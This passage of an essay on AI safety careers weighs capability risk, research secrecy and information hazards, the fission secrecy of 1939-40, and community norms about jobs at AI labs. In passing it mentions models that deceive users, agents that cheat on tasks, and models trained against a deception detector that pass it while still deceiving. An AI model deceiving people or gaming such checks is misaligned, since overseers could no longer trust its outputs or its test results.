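Another test is whether companies would do the work anyway for profit. If they would, a safety researcher who does it adds little safety and should probably choose a problem that the market neglects. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue along these lines that safety researchers can let everyone else advance capabilities and then use the results. But the test is better at identifying wasted effort than harm. If a safety researcher does work today that companies would get to in three years, it can still make dangerous AI arrive earlier, which is why Christiano's point about doing things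 sooner matters.

Who learns the result also matters. An explanation of how models recall information speeds up the field less if only a few alignment researchers read it than if every lab does, although withholding research has its own drawbacks. Inside a frontier lab, keeping findings from rivals offers less protection than it seems to, because a safety team's findings may still reach the colleagues who are training the next model.

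### Three jobs

The table shows how these tests apply to an engineer who runs RLHF for a commercial chatbot, an interpretability researcher who looks for signs that a model is deceiving its users, and an engineer who builds agents to do alignment research. The verdicts are judgment calls, and assessing a real job would require details that its title leaves out.

| Test | RLHF for a chatbot | Interpretability aimed at deception | Agents for alignment research |
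|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect | Mostly capability, through a better product | Safety | Depends on what the lab uses the agents for |
| Safety gains exceed capability gains | Only for some projects, such as reducing sycophancy | Probably, but hard to measure | Doubtful if the agents are as good at capability research |
| Companies would do it for profit | Yes | Mostly not | Yes for the agents, less so for the alignment problems |
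| Who learns the result | The whole company | Possibly only the safety team | Any team that can run the agents |

The RLHF job is close to Anthropic's role in production post-training. Someone who refuses capability work should turn down the job as advertised. They might accept a version limited to problems that get worse as models improve, such as sycophancy, because Ren and colleagues' figures suggest that progress on these is unlikely to come just from greater general ability. The limit would have to hold even in a busy week before a product launch, when a manager needs everyone to work on the model's helpfulness.

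The interpretability job is the easiest to separate from capability work, and its holder can keep it separate by choosing questions carefully. A commenter on the *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* suggested studying models' values rather than everything about how they work, because findings about values are more likely to be useful only for alignment. Others replied that broad understanding might reveal dangers nobody had thought to look for. Both can be right, but a researcher who takes the broader approach should expect more of the findings to help capability teams.

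I am least sure about the third job. The engineer could ask the lab to reserve the agents for alignment, but it would be very hard to check whether anyone had copied the code for another use. However, frontier labs are already building research agents for their capability teams, so one more engineer on the alignment side may not make those teams much faster. General improvements to the agents would be capability work, so the job is easiest to defend if its holder works on parts that capability teams don't need, such as detecting when agents cheat on problems that have no clear score.

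### Whether the line is too fuzzy to use

One of the experts in 80,000 Hours' survey thought the distinction between safety and capability work made sense in the abstract but was "so fuzzy as to often not be useful". Interpretability and robustness, for example, can advance both. The expert also argued that the boundary changes over time. Several years earlier, many people in AI safety had treated interpretability and the alignment of existing models as marginal, and both had since become central. Someone who had avoided every field that looked like capabilities might have missed them. The expert added that even a pure gain in safety can be dangerous if it hides signs of a later problem or persuades a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

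Another expert thought the label "capabilities" is a poor guide to whether a project is good or bad, and advised judging each project by its effects. This is good advice for a researcher with time to think, but it is less useful to someone who wants to tell an employer in advance what they will not do, because an employer can't agree to a separate judgment for every task.

Neither objection shows that refusal is impossible. A person can refuse to scale up pretraining runs or make them more efficient without deciding exactly where the boundary lies, because nobody describes those jobs as mainly safety work. The fuzzy boundary matters most for people who want to stay in a lab and do work that is hard to classify. The expert who found the distinction too fuzzy still wanted labs to favour safety work over capability work and to publish their safety work, and wanted large funders to consider how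 their money affects the balance. Labs and funders would also have to tell the two kinds of work apart to do this.

A blurred line between safety and capability work also lets people choose the label that suits them. Ren and colleagues describe companies that present better models as safer ones, researchers who do the same in grant applications, and papers that count as safety research mainly because a well-known safety team wrote them. They say some of those papers are "one reframing and a new author list away" from looking like ordinary capabilities research. A researcher can check their own project by asking whether a colleague would still call it safety work if the product team had proposed it.

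## What do safety researchers do with capability insights?

Even a carefully chosen safety project can produce a capability insight. Suppose an interpretability researcher learns why a model loses track of the early parts of a long document, and sees a fix that would also make large models cheaper to train. The researcher can tell everyone, the rest of the lab, a few trusted people or nobody. Other safety researchers may need the finding, and a capability team may soon make the same discovery.

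Physicists faced a similar choice over nuclear fission in 1939. Their first attempt at secrecy failed, but their second largely worked, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), which draws on interviews and the physicists' letters.

### Szilard, Joliot and the neutrons

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began worrying about nuclear chain reactions in 1933. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists found scientific secrecy alien. They also thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the version he had in mind at the time.

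In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned of the discovery of fission, which could sustain a chain reaction if each split released more than one new neutron. He asked Enrico Fermi, then at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret, and Fermi answered, "Nuts!" On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris. He warned that bombs might be possible and said he might later cable a proposal to stop publication. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski published in *Nature* their finding that fission releases neutrons.

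The Columbia group had found the same thing independently. After Germany invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, Fermi reluctantly agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. When the French paper arrived, he thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each split releases, which determines whether a chain reaction is self-sustaining.

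On March 31 Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban a detailed plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals to record who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, a rival group in Washington agreed to hold back its papers, and Niels Bohr went along although he doubted that the secret would last. Joliot's team replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because they had read that the Washington group had already announced the neutrons. Szilard explained that the Washington result concerned a different, harmless effect, but Joliot cabled back that he would publish.

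The US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes the refusal to the publication of a single letter. Weart found several other reasons. Joliot believed in open international science. His team could hardly believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as it knew, came from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. If a rival published first, the team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power, which it thought was much closer than a bomb. It also expected private manuscripts to reach Germany anyway.

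The team's next paper, on April 22, reported between three and four neutrons per split (the true figure is about 2.5). It convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and German scientists wrote to the education ministry and the war office in Berlin. Weart concludes that the paper set off official nuclear research in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union.

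Everyone else Szilard's group had approached was cooperating, but Joliot's refusal was enough to end the plan to withhold publication. Joliot was concerned about the danger, but he expected others to publish, and Fermi's letter and the missing cable gave him good reason to. An AI researcher who withholds a finding out of concern about its risks also depends on what other groups do, and usually knows even less about their plans.

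The second attempt began in 1940, after war broke out in Europe. A US government committee told the physicists to censor themselves if they thought it necessary. Szilard withheld his calculations on reactors. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, then found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could serve as a reactor's moderator, which slows neutrons. Fermi "really lost his temper" when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but he kept it secret after a senior colleague at Columbia also asked. Louis Turner at Princeton held back a paper predicting the element later named plutonium.

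That June two Berkeley physicists, who had not seen the connection with bombs, published the first step of Turner's route to plutonium. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, persuade journal editors to send fission papers to his committee. The committee withheld the sensitive ones and circulated them to a few researchers. Breit expected to publish them eventually, with their original dates and a note acknowledging their authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled fission publication in America without any government order. It had the advantage over the 1939 scheme that it needed only American journals to cooperate, and the fall of France had made the danger obvious.

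### What an information hazard is

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this kind of problem a general name in his 2011 paper "Information Hazards". An information hazard is a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. People in AI safety often shorten the term to "infohazard" and usually mean information that would speed up dangerous AI. Some prefer "exfohazard", to make clear that the danger is to the world and not to the person who learns the information.

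Bostrom distinguished several ways in which information can be dangerous. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws notice to an already public idea that few people have taken seriously. Joliot's second paper was partly an attention hazard, since it persuaded physicists in several countries to warn their governments even though it contained no weapon design.

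### MIRI's private research

In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has worked on alignment for more than two decades, began keeping most of its results private unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction yet to worries about dangerous research.

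Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, explained the decision in its *2018 Update* (2018). MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about what it means to aim an AI system at a goal, and Soares could not tell where this work would lead. The results might be like interval arithmetic, which lets a computer track the error in its calculations but does not make them faster, and in that case he thought everyone should have them. But they might also be like probability theory, which cannot sort pictures of cats by itself but helped researchers invent the methods that can. Publishing results of that kind might speed up AI years later in ways nobody could foresee.

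Soares's other main reason was that researchers at MIRI had noticed themselves flinching from ideas they had not yet checked for danger. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that discussions would stay private. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues first and judge its risks later.

MIRI expected the policy to make recruiting, fundraising and getting outside criticism harder, and to slow other researchers who could have used its results. Soares called these drawbacks substantial but thought MIRI's own research would speed up enough to justify them.

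In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research programme MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". In the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon, the institute's new chief executive, wrote that it expected to put policy and communications ahead of research. An employee commenting under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* defended the last big research push as the right bet but said it had produced "(essentially) nothing". A reader there thought that withholding work was a poor way to raise money from the public. The employee replied that fear of speeding up AI explained the closed research, but not the lack of a full list of outputs and spending.

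Ambitious research often fails, and MIRI has not blamed secrecy for the failure of its own. But secrecy kept outsiders from pointing out dead ends or reusing the parts that worked. The secrecy probably prevented little harm, because MIRI was looking for alternatives to the neural network methods that labs went on to scale up. Soares had written in 2018 that if those methods were already close to human-level AI, MIRI's insights were unlikely to affect capabilities much.

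### Conjecture's levels of secrecy

Conjecture, a London company that works on alignment, published a more detailed procedure in July 2022. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) applies only to information that could advance AI capabilities, and excludes anything that is merely embarrassing. It lists five examples:

1. code that trains networks faster;
2. a new technique that does so;
3. a theory that leads to such techniques;
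4. the fact that Conjecture has used a particular published technique;
5. the fact that it is interested in using one.

The last two are attention hazards in Bostrom's sense, because the technique is already public and only Conjecture's interest in it is news.

Staff assign each project one of three levels:

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to make the project more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Only people on a written list | Everyone on the project and the coordinator agree |
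| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture's staff | Everyone on the project agrees, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Already fully open, and nobody can reverse it |

When a project begins, its leader and an "infohazard coordinator", who is the chief executive, choose its level of secrecy. Any new idea that could conceivably advance capabilities starts as secret. Anyone may ask for secrecy, and the chief executive has to justify refusing. A member who wants to bring in another person first asks the project leader, then gives the other members a chance to object, and the coordinator settles any dispute. Staff are supposed to discuss sensitive work aloud instead of writing it down. If an outsider asks, they admit that they are following a secrecy policy. Anyone who leaks on purpose, including a senior leader, loses their job, but an honest mistake does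 not count as deliberate.

An insight is more likely to leak with each additional person who knows it, so short lists matter. If each of 30 people independently has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them keep it is only 21%. At 99% each, it is 74%.

A drawback of requiring everyone's agreement is that a secret shared by 12 people is harder to release than one shared by two. The five examples also don't settle borderline cases, so the project leader and coordinator must judge those themselves.

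The policy also gives the coordinator access to every secret. Conjecture presents this as an advantage, arguing that whoever runs the company should know what it is working on and what it is deliberately leaving alone. Employees can therefore keep a capability insight from the public and most colleagues, but not from the person with the most power to use it. Someone who trusts the chief executive will not mind, but at a lab racing to build stronger models, the same rule would give management a complete list of the ideas its safety staff considered most dangerous.

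### What labs withhold from the public

Frontier labs already withhold many of their findings from the public, mainly to protect their lead. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced tougher reviews and a six-month embargo for some strategically important papers on generative AI. The report drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind wanted to stop competitors from benefiting, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). The rules also made it harder to publish work that might expose weaknesses in its products, which could include a good deal of safety research. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

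Anthropic has described a test closer to a safety researcher's concerns. For each release, it compares the expected benefit for safety with the risk of speeding up AI, and it has a formal review for difficult cases. Anthropic has made much less detail public than Conjecture has.

Safety groups usually publish their interpretability research. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists the field's unsolved problems. Contributors included staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as of METR and Apollo Research, which both test AI models for dangerous behaviour. Capability researchers can use the list to find promising questions as easily as safety researchers can.

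### The dispute over interpretability research

The argument about whether to publish mechanistic interpretability research, which tries to work out the computations inside a neural network, was sharpest in 2023. According to a commenter on the *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, it began partly because people on Twitter worried about H3, an architecture whose designers had drawn on research into induction heads. Marius Hobbhahn, who went on to lead Apollo Research, and Lawrence Chan then wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023).

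Hobbhahn and Chan thought the case for publishing was strong unless a finding helped capabilities more than alignment. Alignment probably needs many people building on one another's work, and newcomers can't build on documents shared only among friends. Publication brings criticism, and researchers check their results more carefully when they know strangers will read them. Publishing also helps people get jobs and grants.

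However, they knew of two capability papers motivated by the induction heads work, and they expected interpretability to become more useful for capabilities as it became more useful for safety. They also thought that a few findings would have most of the effect on capabilities, so five harmless publications are weak evidence that the sixth will be harmless. They advised researchers to show a potentially important discovery to a few trusted people first, and to publish routine results, such as another example of a known mechanism, without much worry.

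One commenter thought even this was too cautious, arguing that publishing would help interpretability far more than capabilities because so few people worked on interpretability and so many on capabilities. The commenter added that interpretability had hardly helped capabilities so far. Another replied that this was only because interpretability did not work well yet, and that a tool for rewriting a game-playing network by hand would teach people a great deal about building stronger ones. This commenter saw "all one tech tree", in which whoever learns to align a powerful AI will have learned most of how to build one along the way.

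In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Soares took a position between these. He guessed that interpretability was not yet close to insights that would significantly advance AI, and accepted that secrecy would hinder the field's growth. But he expected that if interpretability became good enough to matter for safety, it would produce serious capability gains first, and he thought researchers should stop publishing before then. He wanted a network of people at different organisations who would share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learned to advance capabilities.

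The hard part of publishing now and going private later is timing the change. One of the anonymous experts who advised 80,000 Hours warned that teams promising to go private "when it matters" usually stop too late, after they have published a series of clues. Szilard complained in 1935 that most people would think precautions premature until it was too late to take any. A group that plans to close its research later should at least decide in advance what kind of result would trigger the change, because when that result arrives its members will also have papers to finish and reputations to build.

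Sharing insights within a network has risks even if everyone is honest. *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models*, a forum post, proposes that people keep an idea secret if the person who told them thinks it is dangerous, even if they disagree. But the post points out that a listener may half-consciously follow the idea, arrive at it again months later, believe the discovery was their own, and so feel free to publish it.

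Critics of Soares's plan thought he had underestimated the drawbacks of secrecy. One compared interpretability tools with early cars and guns, which improved because thousands of people used them and made small changes. The critic would accept AI capabilities arriving six months sooner if it meant every developer could easily look inside a model. That trade is reasonable if developers use the tools to find dangerous behaviour. But the critic expected them to use the tools to improve their models, which may or may not make the models safer.

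Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought that choosing the right research mattered more than deciding whether to publish it. He argued that if publishing a result would do harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. This is good advice for projects with foreseeable uses, but it does not help with the cases that worried MIRI, where nobody can tell what an insight will lead to until years later.

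The strongest practical objection to secrecy is rediscovery, since withholding a finding only helps until somebody else makes it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a finding would make the whole field advance 1% faster. If others would discover it two months later, withholding it delays the field by about 15 hours. If they would need 18 months, the delay is about five and a half days. An ordinary researcher's resignation delayed one lab by two hours in the earlier example, so withholding an important insight can matter much more than quitting. But very few findings speed up the field by 1%. At 0.01%, withholding a finding for 18 months delays the field by a little over an hour, and the loss to safety researchers who could have used the result is probably greater.

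### What someone inside a lab can withhold

Researchers at a frontier lab mostly cannot decide what happens to their discoveries, though all these arguments assume they can. Employment contracts at technology companies usually give the employer ownership of what staff invent at work and forbid them to disclose it, so the lab decides what the public learns. Norbert Wiener could at least refuse to send a company his missile paper, although he knew it could get a copy from the government. A lab's training team may not need to ask the researcher for anything, because the code is in a shared repository and the results are in a shared log.

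Withholding a capability insight from the public therefore has a different effect from withholding it from one's employer. If an interpretability team at a leading lab finds a cheaper way to train models and the lab keeps it private, rivals learn it later, but the lab can use it the same week. The frontier moves just as fast, or faster if the lab was already ahead. Keeping the finding private may still be worthwhile for someone who accepts the race argument and trusts the lab to use a lead carefully. Someone who wants the most advanced models to arrive later would have to keep the finding from the lab as well.

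Researchers can withhold insights from an employer in a few ways without deceit. They can leave a promising side issue alone, since nobody follows up every lead, write a report that explains how a mechanism works without explaining how to exploit it, or keep quiet about a hunch they have never tested. Researchers normally make such judgments. But deleting results, or reporting that a successful experiment failed, would break the employer's trust and leave other safety researchers relying on false evidence.

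Keeping capability insights private is probably getting harder for safety researchers. Labs increasingly use AI agents to run experiments, and an agent's log may record a surprising result before the researcher has decided what to do about it. Other staff or agents could then find it there.

A more open approach is to agree on limits before the work starts. A safety team could ask for a list, like Conjecture's, of the people who may see its results, with the training teams left off. The lab has a commercial reason to refuse. It may be more willing when the result is a way to detect deception, because keeping the detector away from the people who train the model protects the lab too. Hobbhahn and Chan pointed out that a developer who trains a model against such a test may end up with a model that passes it but still deceives in ways it does not cover. This reason for restricting access doesn't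 apply when the result is a cheaper way to train models.

Social pressure also affects what a safety team shares. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post guessed that Anthropic's interpretability team was under a lot of pressure to produce insights useful for capabilities. Another doubted that managers demanded this and thought the team chose its own research. The first then described a subtler pressure, in which people want to do work that excites their colleagues, who are most excited by better models. These were outsiders' guesses from 2023, but a researcher thinking of joining such a team could ask how often its findings have been used in training and who decided to use them.

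### Whether withholding has delayed anything

The best evidence on the effect of withholding results comes from the carbon measurement that Fermi kept quiet in 1940. German scientists measured carbon themselves later that year and wrongly concluded that it absorbs too many neutrons. They tried to use deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, as the moderator instead, but never got enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The effect of Fermi's silence is easier to see than usual because the people he withheld the number from tried to find it themselves and got it wrong.

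The example has limits. A working reactor would still have left Germany a long way from a bomb. The silence also misled friendly researchers in Britain, who followed the French in treating carbon as an unlikely choice. And a physical constant is easier to keep secret than a training method. A team that suspects a method will work can test it on a small model, so a mistaken measurement is less likely to mislead it for years.

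There is no documented case of a safety researcher's silence delaying an AI capability advance, partly because outsiders don't learn about insights that are successfully kept secret. The available evidence is indirect and concerns the effects publication can have. H3 is one example. Another is *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford that credits close study of attention with many fundamental improvements to models, and argues on that basis that interpretability researchers should look for methods that lead to better models. If the essay is right about the history, withholding some of that work might have slowed progress, though perhaps only until another group did the same analysis.

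No one has shown that DeepMind's embargo slowed its rivals. Researchers who change labs take unpublished knowledge with them. Confidentiality agreements forbid them to hand over secrets, but a person who knows which approach worked at the last lab will find it hard to ignore at the next. Nolan reports an analysis by the data company Zeki, which found that 25% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers suggested that the stricter publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to scientists, although higher pay elsewhere and the shift towards commercial products are at least as likely to explain the departures.

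## How does the AI safety community discourage capability work?

People who turn down capability jobs or keep insights to themselves often have friends and colleagues who expect it of them. The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, nonprofits, funders and online forums that overlaps heavily with effective altruism. Many of its members think that anyone who takes catastrophic risk seriously should not help make frontier AI more powerful. Nobody can enforce this, but career advisers, funders and event organisers can make capability work less attractive, and anyone can criticise the people who do it.

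### How the norm developed

The community worried about speeding up AI long before it discouraged people from taking particular jobs. MIRI, for instance, stopped publishing most of its research in 2018 for that reason. Yet members of the community also helped to start the companies they later worried about. Shane Legg, who had written a PhD thesis on superintelligence, co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis, and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduced them to their first funder. Anthropic raised $580 million in 2022, mostly from people persuaded by its concern for safety.

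That year Scott Alexander, a blogger with a large following in the community, compared the situation to a world in which Exxon and Greenpeace went to the same parties. He said safety advocates did not shame AI companies the way environmentalists shame oil companies because shame would mostly hurt the companies sensitive to it, which at the time were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those companies slowed down, he argued, less careful ones would take the lead. He asked whether readers would rather have OpenAI build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044, or China in 2048.

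Alexander also thought the community would lose a useful alliance. The labs paid for safety teams and gave them access to the latest models, and most other AI researchers were neutral or friendly towards safety. If the community turned against their field, those researchers might come to see the community the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Alexander's dates were invented, and he admitted that a longer delay might give safety research time to succeed.

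Others thought the community was much too friendly. In a forum post from about the same time, someone asked why they kept meeting capability researchers and AI salespeople at effective altruism events, when everyone there seemed to agree that such work was terrible. They thought the community would shun a lobbyist for nuclear weapons makers, and that working on AI capabilities was worse. They were most bothered that nobody even argued about it. Someone who sold AI had just answered their ethical questions with little more than a shrug.

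Most replies opposed ostracism. One person said capability work might be among the most harmful things a person could do and also among the most valuable ways to learn skills for safety work. Another pointed out that the community was far smaller than the AI field, so shunning people might only turn them against safety. A third decided to tell capability researchers that their work was very harmful while staying on good terms with them.

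Some of the social pressure at the time protected the labs. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong. In October 2022 he wrote that influential people had been asking him to delete forum posts or threaten their writers with moderation. One topic they objected to was OpenAI's apparent lack of interest in alignment. He later published this with his colleague Ben Pace in a post about closing an office.

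### What the norm forbids

People word the norm in different ways. A statement that circulated among critics of Anthropic is stricter than 80,000 Hours' rule of thumb. It calls pushing the frontier "highly anti-social" and asks everyone who does it deliberately to stop. It exempts people whose alignment research advances capabilities as an unwanted side effect. Some people accept capability work at Anthropic but not at other labs, while others also object to safety jobs at any company in the race.

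Surveys of how many people hold each view are lacking. The writer who complained about AI salespeople guessed that at least 20% of the community considered ordinary capability work terrible. Of 80,000 Hours' 11 experts, only about three firmly opposed capability roles. More of the community believes that capability work needs a justification than believes it is always wrong.

### The dispute over the 80,000 Hours job board

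80,000 Hours runs a job board that many people in effective altruism treat as a list of recommended employers. In 2023 it described the top AI labs as excellent places to build skills and connections, and the board included some lab jobs outside safety. That May, Remmelt Ellen emailed the staff to object, as *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* recounts.

A bigger argument followed in July 2024, after news of OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements and the departure of several safety staff. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, LessWrong writer Raemon (2024) asked 80,000 Hours and similar organisations to stop advertising any OpenAI jobs. Raemon cited the computing power that OpenAI had promised its safety team and never fully delivered, and a former board member's accusation that Sam Altman had misled the board.

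Raemon accepted that a few people might do good at OpenAI, but thought this took unusual skill and a clear plan, so a job board was the wrong way to recruit them. Raemon also thought that OpenAI should have to earn back the community's trust through actions that required sacrifice, and that another apology from Altman would not be enough, though his departure might be.

Conor Barnes, who manages the board, replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to preventing catastrophe. But he said the board listed jobs because the work could be useful, and that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer. About a month earlier, after the news stories, 80,000 Hours had limited its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, a small share of the jobs OpenAI advertised. Barnes defended the security listings by arguing that even a reckless company should keep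 its models from leaking.

Critics doubted that outsiders could tell which jobs were about safety. One advertisement for an alignment researcher also invited applicants to push the frontier of what language models could do. Barnes judged jobs mostly by how OpenAI described each team, and said he would change his mind if a team's published research did not match its description. Raemon thought this gave too much credit to a company with OpenAI's record. Another safety researcher would have been shocked if anyone hired for the advertised job had ended up doing capability research against their will. Habryka had heard that OpenAI put subtler pressure on safety staff to make their work useful for products.

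One critic argued that 80,000 Hours' OpenAI job listing would mainly sway people who were undecided, by suggesting that 80,000 Hours approved. Everyone in AI had already heard of OpenAI, the critic said, so anyone with the judgement to do good there would not need a job board to find it. I find this persuasive about OpenAI in general but less so about particular teams, since an engineer might never have thought of protecting model weights as safety work.

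A community organiser considered telling people not to trust 80,000 Hours until it put warnings on its job board. Others worried that such threats would make its staff defensive. 80,000 Hours did rewrite its disclaimers, so the campaign won clearer wording but not the removal it had asked for. 80,000 Hours had already narrowed its listings before Raemon posted because of OpenAI's behaviour, though earlier complaints like Ellen's may have helped.

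### Conditions on grants

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, attaches a financial penalty to its PhD fellowships for fellows who take certain AI jobs. Its *Technical PhD Fellowships* describes a scheme that pays tuition for five years and a stipend of $40,000 a year. In return, fellows promise to give half of their pre-tax pay, including shares and bonuses, to charity if, within two years of finishing, they join a company that is racing to build AGI and is not pushing for strong, binding regulation. The fellowship lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as such companies. The terms give no end date for the donations.

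A fellow who took a lab job at $400,000 a year would give away $200,000 in the first year, as much as the whole five-year stipend. The rule covers every job at these companies, including safety research, because the institute thinks that even safety researchers who move there do more harm than good. This avoids the hard question of which jobs count as capability work, but it penalises the researchers most likely to make a lab safer.

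Other funders left the choice to the people they supported. In 2023 a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for much independent safety research, personally opposed taking non-safety jobs at the big labs but thought safety work there was a good or even great idea. The manager said that some people the fund had supported went on to work at Anthropic or DeepMind. One of the fund's evaluators suspected that a shortage of grants was sending more people to the labs, and knew people who were interviewing for capability teams at Anthropic because they wanted a secure job close to safety and could find nothing else. If that is common, a funder can reduce capability work more by paying for alternatives than by making rules.

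### Offices and events

Lightcone also ran a free shared office in Berkeley from August 2021, where around 500 to 600 people worked or visited. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka and Pace (2023) explain why they closed it. Habryka had come to fear that the whole AI safety community was doing harm. He thought it had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that people worried about AGI had done much of the work of bringing it closer. He no longer wanted to support the community indiscriminately.

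People had not needed to avoid capability work to use the office. Lightcone let in people whose work on existential risk it admired, and people in good standing with the wider community, such as those with a major grant or a well-known organisation. Pace wrote that in the last year he had mostly relied on the second criterion, and that it had let in many people he did not think cared about ethics. Closing the office was a blunt response, because safety researchers lost their desks too. Pace had interviewed 13 users and the heads of three organisations based there, and gave everyone about two months to move.

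Lightcone now runs Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley that charges most of its users. In *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure*, Mikhail Samin (2025) complained that Habryka was willing to rent it to AI labs for recruiting capability researchers, perhaps at a higher price. Habryka called this "technically true" but said the price might be three or four times the usual cost or more. He argued that at a high enough price, the lab would lose more than it gained, and Lightcone could spend the money on its own work. *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure* makes the same complaint and adds that Lighthaven had hosted an event where Sam Altman spoke and that some donors regretted their gifts.

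Habryka's surcharge is a tax on capability recruiting, much like a tax on pollution, while Samin thinks a nonprofit that exists to protect humanity should refuse to host such recruiting. The surcharge works only if Lightcone can estimate what a recruiting event is worth to a lab, because a lab that finds one excellent researcher might gladly pay four times the normal price.

At the community's conferences, labs have adapted to the norm against capability work. A DeepMind employee who ran the company's stall at two EA Global conferences, the main gatherings of effective altruists, said the stall promoted alignment jobs but that staff would discuss capability roles if visitors asked.

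### Mechanize

In April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI, a research group that measures and forecasts AI progress, to start Mechanize, a company that would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data so that AI agents could learn to do people's jobs. Dyos (2025) reports in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that the company's aim was to automate all work.

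The public reaction was mostly about jobs. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, praised the founders' earlier work but was "sad to see this" and expected automation to be a huge loss for most people, according to Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI*. People in the safety community also complained of disloyalty. Epoch had accepted money from funders worried about AI risk and had looked for donors and staff on the Effective Altruism Forum. One prominent member of the community called a founder a "sellout and traitor".

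The founder replied that Mechanize did not plan to make substantial use of benchmarks, datasets or tools from previous jobs. Several people on the forum thought the charge of betrayal was unfair. The founders had openly doubted the usual arguments about AI risk for some time, and nobody showed that they had broken a promise. Their critics thought they were making a dangerous mistake, but that was a disagreement about AI, and a person could think Mechanize was harmful without thinking its founders had betrayed anyone.

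Donors had a better complaint. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, said he had become more sceptical of AI risk as he learned more, and that on balance he now supported faster development. One forum user asked whether Epoch owed donors a refund if it was still spending money they had given earlier for the sake of safety. But the donors had paid for research on AI trends, and Epoch had delivered it.

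The episode also led to an argument about hiring. One forum user concluded that safety organisations should hire people who share their values. Sevilla thought a range of views helped Epoch work out what would happen. Forecasts from a group that hired only people worried about AI would be easy to dismiss, and people who were not worried would have less reason to take part. But if a group hires more widely, some of its staff may leave to build AI.

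The criticism does not seem to have slowed Mechanize. An investor from the effective altruism community said that the founders had no trouble raising money and that his investment had only taken the place of someone else's. A supporter later wrote that Mechanize seemed mostly to sell coding environments to Anthropic. If so, people who accept capability work at Anthropic cannot easily condemn Mechanize for the same work.

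### Samin's appeal to Anthropic's staff

Also in late 2025, Samin published a long case against trusting Anthropic, addressed largely to its employees. He argued that the company attracted idealistic staff by promising to be different, then became an ordinary competitor. Two early investors had understood from Dario Amodei that Anthropic would not push the frontier, yet in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus and described it as leading the frontier. Some employees said the supposed promise had been only a strategic priority at the time. Samin also accused the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety laws and of quietly dropping a commitment to arrange its finances so that it could afford to pause training.

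He asked employees to "seriously consider stopping work on advancing general AI capabilities" or to press the company for stronger governance. He also asked them to write down in advance what evidence would make them leave. He advised people considering non-safety roles there to ask whether the company was what it appeared to be.

The replies divided along the same lines as the responses when Samin first described the project. One person had warned him that many people already believed both that Anthropic's leaders misled their safety-minded staff and that capability work there was among the best things a person could do, because Anthropic would spend more on safety than its rivals. Evidence of broken promises would not change their minds. Another agreed with most of his criticisms but still thought the capability work did more good than harm.

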